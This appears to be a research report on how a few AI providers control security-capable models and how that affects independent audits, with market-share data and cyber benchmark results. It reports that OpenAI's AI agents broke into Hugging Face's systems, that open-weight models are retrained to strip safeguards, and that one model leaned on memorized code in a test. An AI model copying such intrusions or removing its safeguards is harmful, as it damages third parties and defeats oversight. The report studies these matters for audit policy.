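# Concentration of AI security capability in a few providers, and its effect on the independent auditing of AI systems

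## What an independent audit is, and how it can depend on the company being audited

An independent audit of an AI system is an examination of the system or its developer by a third party that the developer does not control, and it produces conclusions that others can rely on. Customers, insurers, investors and governments want such audits, much as shareholders want audited accounts, because the company knows more than they do and has an interest in a favorable result.

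Auditors now use AI models to do part of this work. A model can read more logs than a team of people could, search software for flaws, and attack another model to test its safeguards. Some of the strongest models for these jobs belong to the companies that auditors examine, and those companies decide who may use them and for what. An auditor may therefore need the audited company's permission both to examine its systems and to use its models for the audit.

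### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as a rigorous check by outsiders of whether the developer's statements about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditors must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The paper uses "assessment" more broadly, for any work that checks a claim or measures a property. Every audit is therefore an assessment, but someone who tests a chatbot through its public website and publishes the results has done an assessment and not an audit. In this report, "outside assessor" means anyone who does either.

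Lawmakers and companies use the words more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims and supplement its expertise "where appropriate". Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires a narrow audit. Leading developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and an independent auditor must check that they follow them, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company could pass this audit by following an unambitious plan. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor measure the company against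 standards it did not write.

An auditor's work includes verifying a company's claims and testing its models. To verify a claim, the auditor might check a figure for the computing power used to train a model, or read decision logs and interview staff to see whether a promised safety review took place. At a minimum, the auditor tests a model by sending it many prompts through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. Deeper tests require access to the probabilities behind each word of the answer, the model's internal activity, or a version without safety guardrails, which shows the worst the model could do if those guardrails failed.

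How much access an auditor needs to a model's internals depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, consider three resources: this access, the number of queries the auditor can make, and the computing power available for analysis. In their experiments, queries and computing power mattered more for estimating how differently a system treats two groups of people, while access mattered more for catching a developer who had doctored the evidence.

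An auditor examining security asks whether a thief could take the model or its users' data, and whether the company's defences would hold against an attack. For this work, the auditor may want a model with strong security capability, meaning the ability to find and fix software flaws, write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in), analyse attacks and test systems for weaknesses. The same ability helps an auditor investigate an incident. In July and August 2026, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how OpenAI's AI agents came to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

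*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) classifies that investigation as an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get nearly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees. Most earlier outside evaluations tested models through an API.

"Independent" also needs a definition. Brundage and colleagues rule out a company's own internal audit department, and they want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, requiring evaluators to be free of undue influence from both the developer and whoever supplies the infrastructure for the evaluation, such as computing power and access to models. The requirement about suppliers matters here because an auditor who examines OpenAI with a model from Anthropic, its main rival, has no tie to OpenAI,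 but Anthropic could still shape or stop the work.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much power a supplier has over an auditor depends on how it makes its models available. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider owns or rents, and users send it requests without ever holding a copy. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places these on a scale with steps in between, such as offering a model only inside an app, offering it through an API, or letting customers train the hosted model further for their own purposes.

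According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of use, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It loses all these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded.

| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the user asks | The provider has it | Only the user has it |
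| Blocking a kind of request | The provider can, by training the model or by filtering requests | Training may still make the model decline, but the user can undo it |
| Limiting the amount of use | The provider sets the limit | The user's hardware and budget set it |
| Changing or withdrawing the model | The provider can, at any time | Nobody can, for copies already downloaded |

A refusal occurs when a hosted model or its filter declines a request under the provider's safety rules or passes it to a weaker model. Users of open-weight models can avoid refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable the safeguards. Attackers can avoid refusals the same way, and providers give that as a reason for keeping their strongest models hosted.

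Who holds the copy also affects how long an audit can be repeated. Brundage and colleagues want a second auditor to be able to repeat the first one's work and check the result. That is possible years later with a downloaded model, but with a hosted one only while the provider keeps the same version running.

The distinction is less clear than it looks in the table. Many people use open-weight models on rented servers, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes hosts that serve nominally the same model with different safety filters, context lengths and numerical precision. A host can monitor the auditor's use or refuse service, but the auditor can move to another host or download the model. Open weights also don't guarantee a supply of new models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that a developer can stop releasing improved versions, or release them under a tighter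 licence. The old copy still works, but it falls further behind the models that the auditor has to examine.

### Three kinds of dependence

An auditor can depend on the audited company for access to the system being audited, for the tools to audit it, and for money or permission to publish. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others, though people often group them all under "access".

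The most familiar way an audit depends on the company is through access to what is being examined. Nobody outside a company can inspect its unreleased models, logs or internal decisions unless the company, a court or a regulator lets them in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, during the visit to OpenAI, the investigators could not query the main model involved in the break-in. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This restriction may well have been prudent, but the investigators still had to work without the model.

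Tool dependence is an auditor's reliance on models from the audited company or one of its few rivals. METR's team had over a thousand transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. At first, OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which filter requests that look like hacking, interfered with this. OpenAI then let the team use the model without them, which METR called crucial to the work. A legal right to see the transcripts would not have given the team that access to the model.

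Relying on the audited company's tools also raises a question of confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues want to stop the company from watching or influencing an auditor's tests, since a company that knows the questions can prepare for them. They also want companies to promise not to keep the test material, or train on it, without the auditor's consent. An auditor whose own tools run on the company's servers has to rely more on that promise.

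The oldest worry about auditors' independence, familiar from financial auditing, is that the audited company may pay the auditor or control what it publishes. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The heads of both companies had publicly supported evaluators' editorial freedom the month before.

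An auditor can feel this kind of pressure even without a contract. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because the auditor may still suspect that future work or access depends on pleasing the client. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It said that worry about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future had affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

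Some arrangements fall under two of these headings at once. METR accepted free API credits from OpenAI and spent about $400,000 of them on the investigation. The credits were both a tool and a sort of payment in kind. Adan and colleagues sensibly classify such gifts by whether the supplier can withdraw them at its own discretion, so they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource and a provider's credits as only partly so.

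### The worry in six steps

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about fifty organisations and withheld it from the public. The complaint in Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* was that a private company was deciding alone which critical infrastructure to defend first. The essay called for independent auditing, and for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Applied to auditors, the complaint becomes an argument with six steps:

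1. A few companies supply most AI services.
2. The models with the best security capability are hosted models from a few companies.
3. Auditors need that capability.
4. Providers limit its use, on their own account or because a government has told them to.
5. These limits, or reliance on tools that the provider supplies, make audits weaker or less independent.
6. Substitutes, such as open-weight models, rival companies' models and human experts, do not close the gap.

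Of these steps, market concentration matters least. If fifty companies shared the market evenly but only two had a model that could analyse a serious attack, auditors would have the same problem. If open-weight models were as good at security work as hosted ones, auditors could use them instead, and market concentration would have little effect on the tools available to them.

Whether auditors need AI security capability depends on the audit. They can interview a safety team or check that a board received a report without a model that writes exploits. Testing a company's defences, or reconstructing what hundreds of agents did during a break-in, can require AI security capability. The concern about depending on the audited company is therefore strongest for security audits and incident investigations, and doesn't apply to every kind of audit.

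Weakness and dependence are also separate faults in an audit. An embedded assessor using an unfiltered model from the audited company may do excellent work while depending on the company for that model. An outsider who runs an open-weight model on a university's computers avoids that dependence but may miss the flaw. Goyal and colleagues similarly describe the choice as a spectrum from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. Evidence that provider-supplied tools make audits better therefore does not refute the claim that they make audits less independent.

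The argument fails if an auditor using substitutes would reach the same conclusions, even if the substitutes don't match the best hosted model.

### Why fewer companies may be easier to audit

Concentration could also help auditors. Brundage and colleagues deliberately place their audits "upstream", at the developers whose models other companies build into products, where one improvement reaches many products. They argue that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Concentration also leaves fewer developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit of the depth they recommend for the most advanced developers might cost $1 million or more. Expert auditors are also scarce, and a small profession might manage to cover five developers but could not cover five hundred. Auditors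 who see several leading companies can also compare them and carry good practice from one to another.

This argument holds only if auditors get access and can speak freely, which is harder to secure when there are few companies. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it brings in 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. An audit firm that served only leading AI developers, all paying the same fees, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 percent and at least eleven to keep each below 10 percent. Brundage and colleagues concede that there may be too few such developers to meet these limits, and suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI or that auditors could also take other kinds of clients. The Illinois law will require large developers to have an audit every year, but each developer will still hire its own auditor.

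## Market data: how concentrated AI services are

In the best published spending data, Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of the money that American businesses spend on AI models. Other companies lead when usage is measured by the amount of text processed. On two large services that pass requests to many developers' models, open-weight models handled more than 70% of the tokens by the autumn of 2026. So the first step of the argument, that a few companies supply most AI services, depends on whether one measures spending or text processed.

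### Spending and paying customers

The most recent figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to businesses and can therefore see which AI companies they pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Anthropic had passed OpenAI only in April, when The Decoder (2026) reported figures of 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI.

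These percentages are based on customer counts, so a firm with one cheap subscription counts the same as a firm that runs thousands of agents, and a firm that pays both companies appears in both figures. Anthropic's lead is larger in dollars. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, puts Anthropic's share of token spending on Ramp at 60.5% in the week ending October 23.

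Ramp's data cover more than 85,000 US businesses and lean towards start-ups and technology firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, charts these data and states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but Ramp's figure was 55.9% of its own customers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 88% of surveyed organisations in 2025, because it counts any use of AI, paid or not.

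Investors publish the other widely quoted shares. Menlo Ventures (2025), which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed companies in mid-2025 and gave Anthropic 32% of enterprise use in working products, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta's Llama 9% and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, 1%. a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed enterprises about their budgets and gave OpenAI about 56%. Each firm ranked a company it had invested in first. This doesn't prove bias, because one survey measured use and the other asked about spending, but neither ranking is strong evidence on its own. Both surveys had the same three American companies at the top.

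The ranking of those three changes quickly. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by the middle of 2025. A provider's lead may therefore not last, but the company that has gained most from OpenAI's decline so far is another provider of hosted models.

Revenue figures are more reliable, because companies are legally liable for what they tell investors. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in the filing for its share sale, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to SaaStr. But calculating market share also requires comparable figures from rivals, and Google sells its models as part of a far larger business.

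Buyers are concentrated too. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Market shares measured by spending therefore mostly reflect the preferences of this small group. If a few hundred heavy users switched providers, the shares could change more than if thousands of new customers signed up.

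### Tokens processed

Vercel and OpenRouter each run a gateway, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection, so they can count the tokens each model processes. The figures below for Vercel's gateway come from two editions of Vercel's index, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and a later one, except the August figures, which come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

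| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In October heise online (2026), a German technology news site, reported that the share of tokens had passed 70% for the first time.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens over twelve months, also shows a shift toward open-weight models. Their share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Models without downloadable weights still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

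Open-weight models have a larger share of tokens than of spending because their tokens are cheaper. If they process 78% of the tokens for about 26% of the spending, and closed models process 22% for about 74%, then the average token from a closed model costs about ten times as much. The same calculation with Vercel's August figures gives about eight times.

Much of the growth comes from agents, which call a model repeatedly and resend the same files and instructions each time. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests that appeared to come from people. By November, agents accounted for 79% of its tokens. In one week that month, agent requests cost 12 cents per million tokens, while human users' requests cost 41 cents. A large share of tokens may therefore mean that a model does a lot of low-cost, repetitive reading.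 An auditor with a million pages of logs might want such a model, but token share is weak evidence of which model could find the flaw that an attacker used.

Gateway customers are also unusual. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and never appear in these data, while a company that likes to compare models has a reason to use a gateway. OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market", and both gateways profit from customers who want variety. Even at Vercel, only about one in eight enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, when such models processed 29% of the tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

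The data from Ramp, Vercel and OpenRouter do not include self-hosting. A university that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines pays no provider for tokens and sends nothing through a gateway. This kind of use would make an auditor least dependent on a provider, but these sources contain no estimate of how much of it there is.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600, while forty firms with 1% each add 40 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

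The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use the index to screen mergers. Under their 2023 guidelines, a market that scores between 1,000 and 1,800 is moderately concentrated, and one above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If a merger adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that it would harm competition. The FTC's chairman said in February 2025 that the agency would keep these guidelines. The 1,800 threshold is a convention, and the 2010 guidelines set it at 2,500.

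An example with invented shares shows how much depends on the definition of the market. Suppose that three providers of hosted models have 40%, 30% and 20% of sales, and ten small ones have 1% each:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10 × 1² = 2,910

That is highly concentrated, equivalent to about three and a half equal firms. Now suppose that hosted models are only 70% of all use, and that the other 30% is self-hosted use of open-weight models, split evenly among ten other developers. Every hosted share shrinks to seven-tenths of its old value, and each open-weight developer has 3%:

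28² + 21² + 14² + 10 × 0.7² + 10 × 3² ≈ 1,516

The market is now only moderately concentrated, though no provider has lost a customer. With these shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) falls below 1,800 once open-weight use exceeds about 22% of the total.

The result also depends on the assumption that open-weight use is split evenly among developers. If all of it came from one developer, the HHI would be about 2,326, still well above the threshold. Real use is fairly close to this case. In June, DeepSeek's models processed 22.6% of all tokens on Vercel's gateway, more than three-quarters of the open-weight total. The leading developer can change, however. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor who analysed OpenRouter's data, describes how DeepSeek lost its early lead there to MiniMax and Kimi, and how later releases from other Chinese developers shifted the shares again.

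The same calculation with real market shares, published by Menlo Ventures for mid-2025, gives an HHI between 2,131 and 2,300. The five named developers contribute 32² + 25² + 20² + 9² + 1² = 2,131. The unattributed 13% of the market adds almost nothing if many small firms share it and 169 if one firm has it all. A market in this range is highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines but only moderately concentrated under the 2010 guidelines. Excluding Llama and DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, raises the range to about 2,530 to 2,740, assuming the unattributed 13% consists of hosted models.

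Concentration is higher when measured by spending. Published summaries of Menlo Ventures' end-of-2025 report give Anthropic 40% of enterprise spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for an HHI of between 2,770 and 2,914. On Ramp, Anthropic's 60.5% of token spending contributes 3,660 points by itself. On OpenRouter, all the developers of closed models together had 22% of the tokens in late November, which would add only 484 points even if one company had the whole share. The samples differ, but most of the gap between 3,660 and 484 comes from counting dollars on Ramp and tokens on OpenRouter.

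Including open-weight developers in the HHI is also a problem for auditors, because the index counts a large share as a sign of power over customers. If every auditor used downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, the index would show a monopoly, even though DeepSeek couldn't cut any of them off.

An auditor who rents machines to run an open-weight model depends on the host, so it makes more sense to count hosts. OpenRouter listed 78 companies that serve models at the start of the twelve-month period and 131 at the end, and several often compete to serve the same model.

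### Chinese models in American companies

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their use by American firms is a test of whether buyers have real alternatives. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies alike were adopting them (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and say companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs consider this a security risk, which gives them a reason to stress how widespread it is. Still, adoption by a company as large as Airbnb suggests that the models are useful for business.

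Ramp's figures suggest a smaller change. Ramp can't see which model a firm runs, so it counts payments to platforms that offer many companies' models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used such a platform in June, up from 4.5% in January. By August the share was 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

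This measure could be too high or too low. The platforms also sell access to closed models, so Ramp thinks the true share using open-weight models is probably lower. But Constellation Research points out that a large American cloud company may serve a model developed in China. The customer would then pay the cloud company, and Ramp's count of specialist platforms could miss the payment. It could also miss a firm that buys a product, such as Cursor, with a Chinese model inside it. So the House chairs' examples and Ramp's low percentages may both be accurate.

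The firms that use these platforms are adding suppliers more than replacing them. In June, 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median business that pays for AI. Fortune (2026) similarly concluded in August that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated what American businesses bought, though "at least a minor shift" towards Chinese models was under way.

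This is good evidence that alternatives exist for ordinary business tasks, but nearly all the firms that tried them kept paying the leading providers, so it is weaker evidence that anyone could do without those providers.

### What competition authorities have examined

Competition authorities have paid more attention to the links between AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power than to shares of model sales. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. In a joint statement that July, the CMA, the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission and the US Justice Department warned that a few companies might control chips, computing power, data and expertise. They also warned that firms that were already strong might extend their power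 into AI, and that partnerships between them might make both problems worse.

In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the deals could make it costly for a developer to change cloud companies and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The report described possible harms but did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

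These links matter to an auditor who wants to avoid hosted models but can't afford the hardware to run a large open-weight one. The auditor has to rent that hardware, and cloud computing is concentrated too. In July 2025 the CMA concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure. An auditor examining Anthropic could therefore turn down free use of Claude and run a Chinese model on a server rented from Amazon, but would still depend on one of Anthropic's largest investors. This tie is much weaker than using Claude itself, because the auditor can change hosts.

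### How many providers firms use

Switching is easier for a customer who already has accounts with several providers. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian found early in 2026 that 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. Kharazian suggested that different teams in a firm might prefer different models, which would make the overlap last, or that firms might be trying out a second provider before choosing one, which would make it shrink.

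The October figures support the first explanation. Since 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, at least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% paid both, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. Among the heavy users on model-serving platforms, the June figures imply that 82.6% paid both.

Companies that build software on these models mix them even more freely. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads on its gateway use more than 30 different models on average, and that customers of open models show no loyalty to particular developers. Software can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and the user may never notice.

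An auditor could also open accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic in an afternoon, but the second account doesn't help if both companies refuse the same security task. Most of the firms in Ramp's data want help with work that every provider will sell, so a provider that declines to write a working exploit loses little of their business. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and customer service accounted for another 13.3%.

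### What market shares leave out

None of these figures separates security work from other uses of AI. Market share can also be a poor guide to who has security capability, because a provider that limits its strongest security model to a few dozen approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, earns little from it. Finding out which providers have that capability requires testing the models themselves.

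The figures also don't show whether an auditor can switch providers. An auditor needs a model that is good enough for the particular job, a provider that permits the job, and terms that keep the audit confidential. An auditor who accepts a slightly worse model may miss a problem. A company replacing a customer chatbot can accept one if the price is low enough, and it may not need the special permission or the confidentiality terms.

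Auditors also have little bargaining power as customers. SaaStr calculates that a 100-person firm among Ramp's top 1% of spenders pays about $957,000 a month for AI. Such a firm would spend the roughly $400,000 of credits used in METR's investigation at OpenAI in less than two weeks. Large customers can hope that a provider will make an exception to its rules to keep their business, but an auditor has to rely on the provider's goodwill, its interest in a credible audit, or the law.

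## Tests of models: how far open ones lag, and how often hosted ones refuse security work

In tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by roughly four to seven months. That gap can still determine whether a model completes a task. On the hardest simulated network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), two recent OpenAI models broke in on every run they finished, while the best open-weight model never did. But hosted models refuse some legitimate security work. The most detailed study of those refusals covers models from 2024.

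### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's cybersecurity benchmark results into a single score called the Cyber ECI. Lee and Barry used these scores to estimate the lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, led the open-weight models with 160 points. The hosted models closest to it were GPT-5.4 (March, 157 points), GPT-5.5 (April, 162) and Claude Mythos Preview (April, 165), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests, so a gap of two or three points may mean little.

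Lee and Barry counted back from October, when they made the estimate. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by release dates it was only about five months behind GPT-5.4. Counting from the current date makes more sense for an auditor who needs a model now, because the auditor's tools fall further behind each month until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Open-weight models seem to be closer in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In May, Epoch AI had estimated an average general lag of four months. Timing may explain some of the difference from Lee and Barry's figure, which they published before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in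 November. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, which matters to an auditor whose clients forbid Chinese models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures open models' lag behind the frontier by release dates. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take human experts, gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model.

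| Estimate | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Hacking tasks, by length | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
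| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Combined cybersecurity score | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### The UK institute's tests

For its July estimate, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of the tasks needed only a technical background, while eight would typically need more than ten years of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

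AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, and thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them.

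CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capability of any open-weight model when it was released, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

By December, AISI had new ranges with stronger defences, and an open-weight model had caught up with a hosted model that Anthropic restricts. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model with one that Anthropic released in June. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that, on a small corporate network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close.

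There were too few runs to show which model is better, since a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten. The results support AISI's conclusion that the gap has broadly held, since Moonshot released Kimi's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could break into the hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network that had been through a security design review and had "no intentionally planted route to compromise". GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed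 every time.

Zero Energy is the closest of these tests to a real security audit, because an auditor who tests a company's defences doesn't know whether a way in exists. But it still overstates the models' ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Despite the test's limitations, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

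A model that fails on Zero Energy can still help an auditor. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every Zero Energy run, but METR used it for most of its reading at OpenAI.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting a known one

Mythos Preview could both find flaws and exploit them, but several impressive results from open-weight models show only that they can exploit flaws, because the researchers first gave the model the flaw or a strong clue to it.

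NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a test of whether a model can develop a complete exploit "given a vulnerability". According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while July's open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, achieved none.

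Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was much better at this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build exploits from start to finish without help, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has defended its decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so their warning about a freely downloadable rival suits their employer. But their finding on exploits fits an experiment by outsiders.

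The experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues, 2026) used security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaw from each fix and built an attack that ran when a user opened a web page. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows which lines of code the programmers changed, so the model did not have to search the whole browser for a mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't reproduce the work of participants in Anthropic's access programme, who used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

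The security company Irregular tested the search for flaws more directly. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model drew on code memorized from training. A model that has memorized the original version of a program can look for what has changed. In some runs this gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding already made. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects comparisons involving either open or closed models. Auditors may not get this help from a model, because they may be examining private code that no model has seen.

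Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 13 scenarios that each require a whole attack. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result that Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on this benchmark of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3's average can't be higher than 3/13, or 23%, because it never completed the other ten scenarios. So if Irregular used the same scenarios for all three models, GLM-5.3 was behind both OpenAI models, and far behind GPT-6 Astra.

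Irregular's hardest suite, FrontierCyber, involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the top category. Open-weight developers are therefore trying to catch up with models that are improving quickly.

### What a lag means in hours of work

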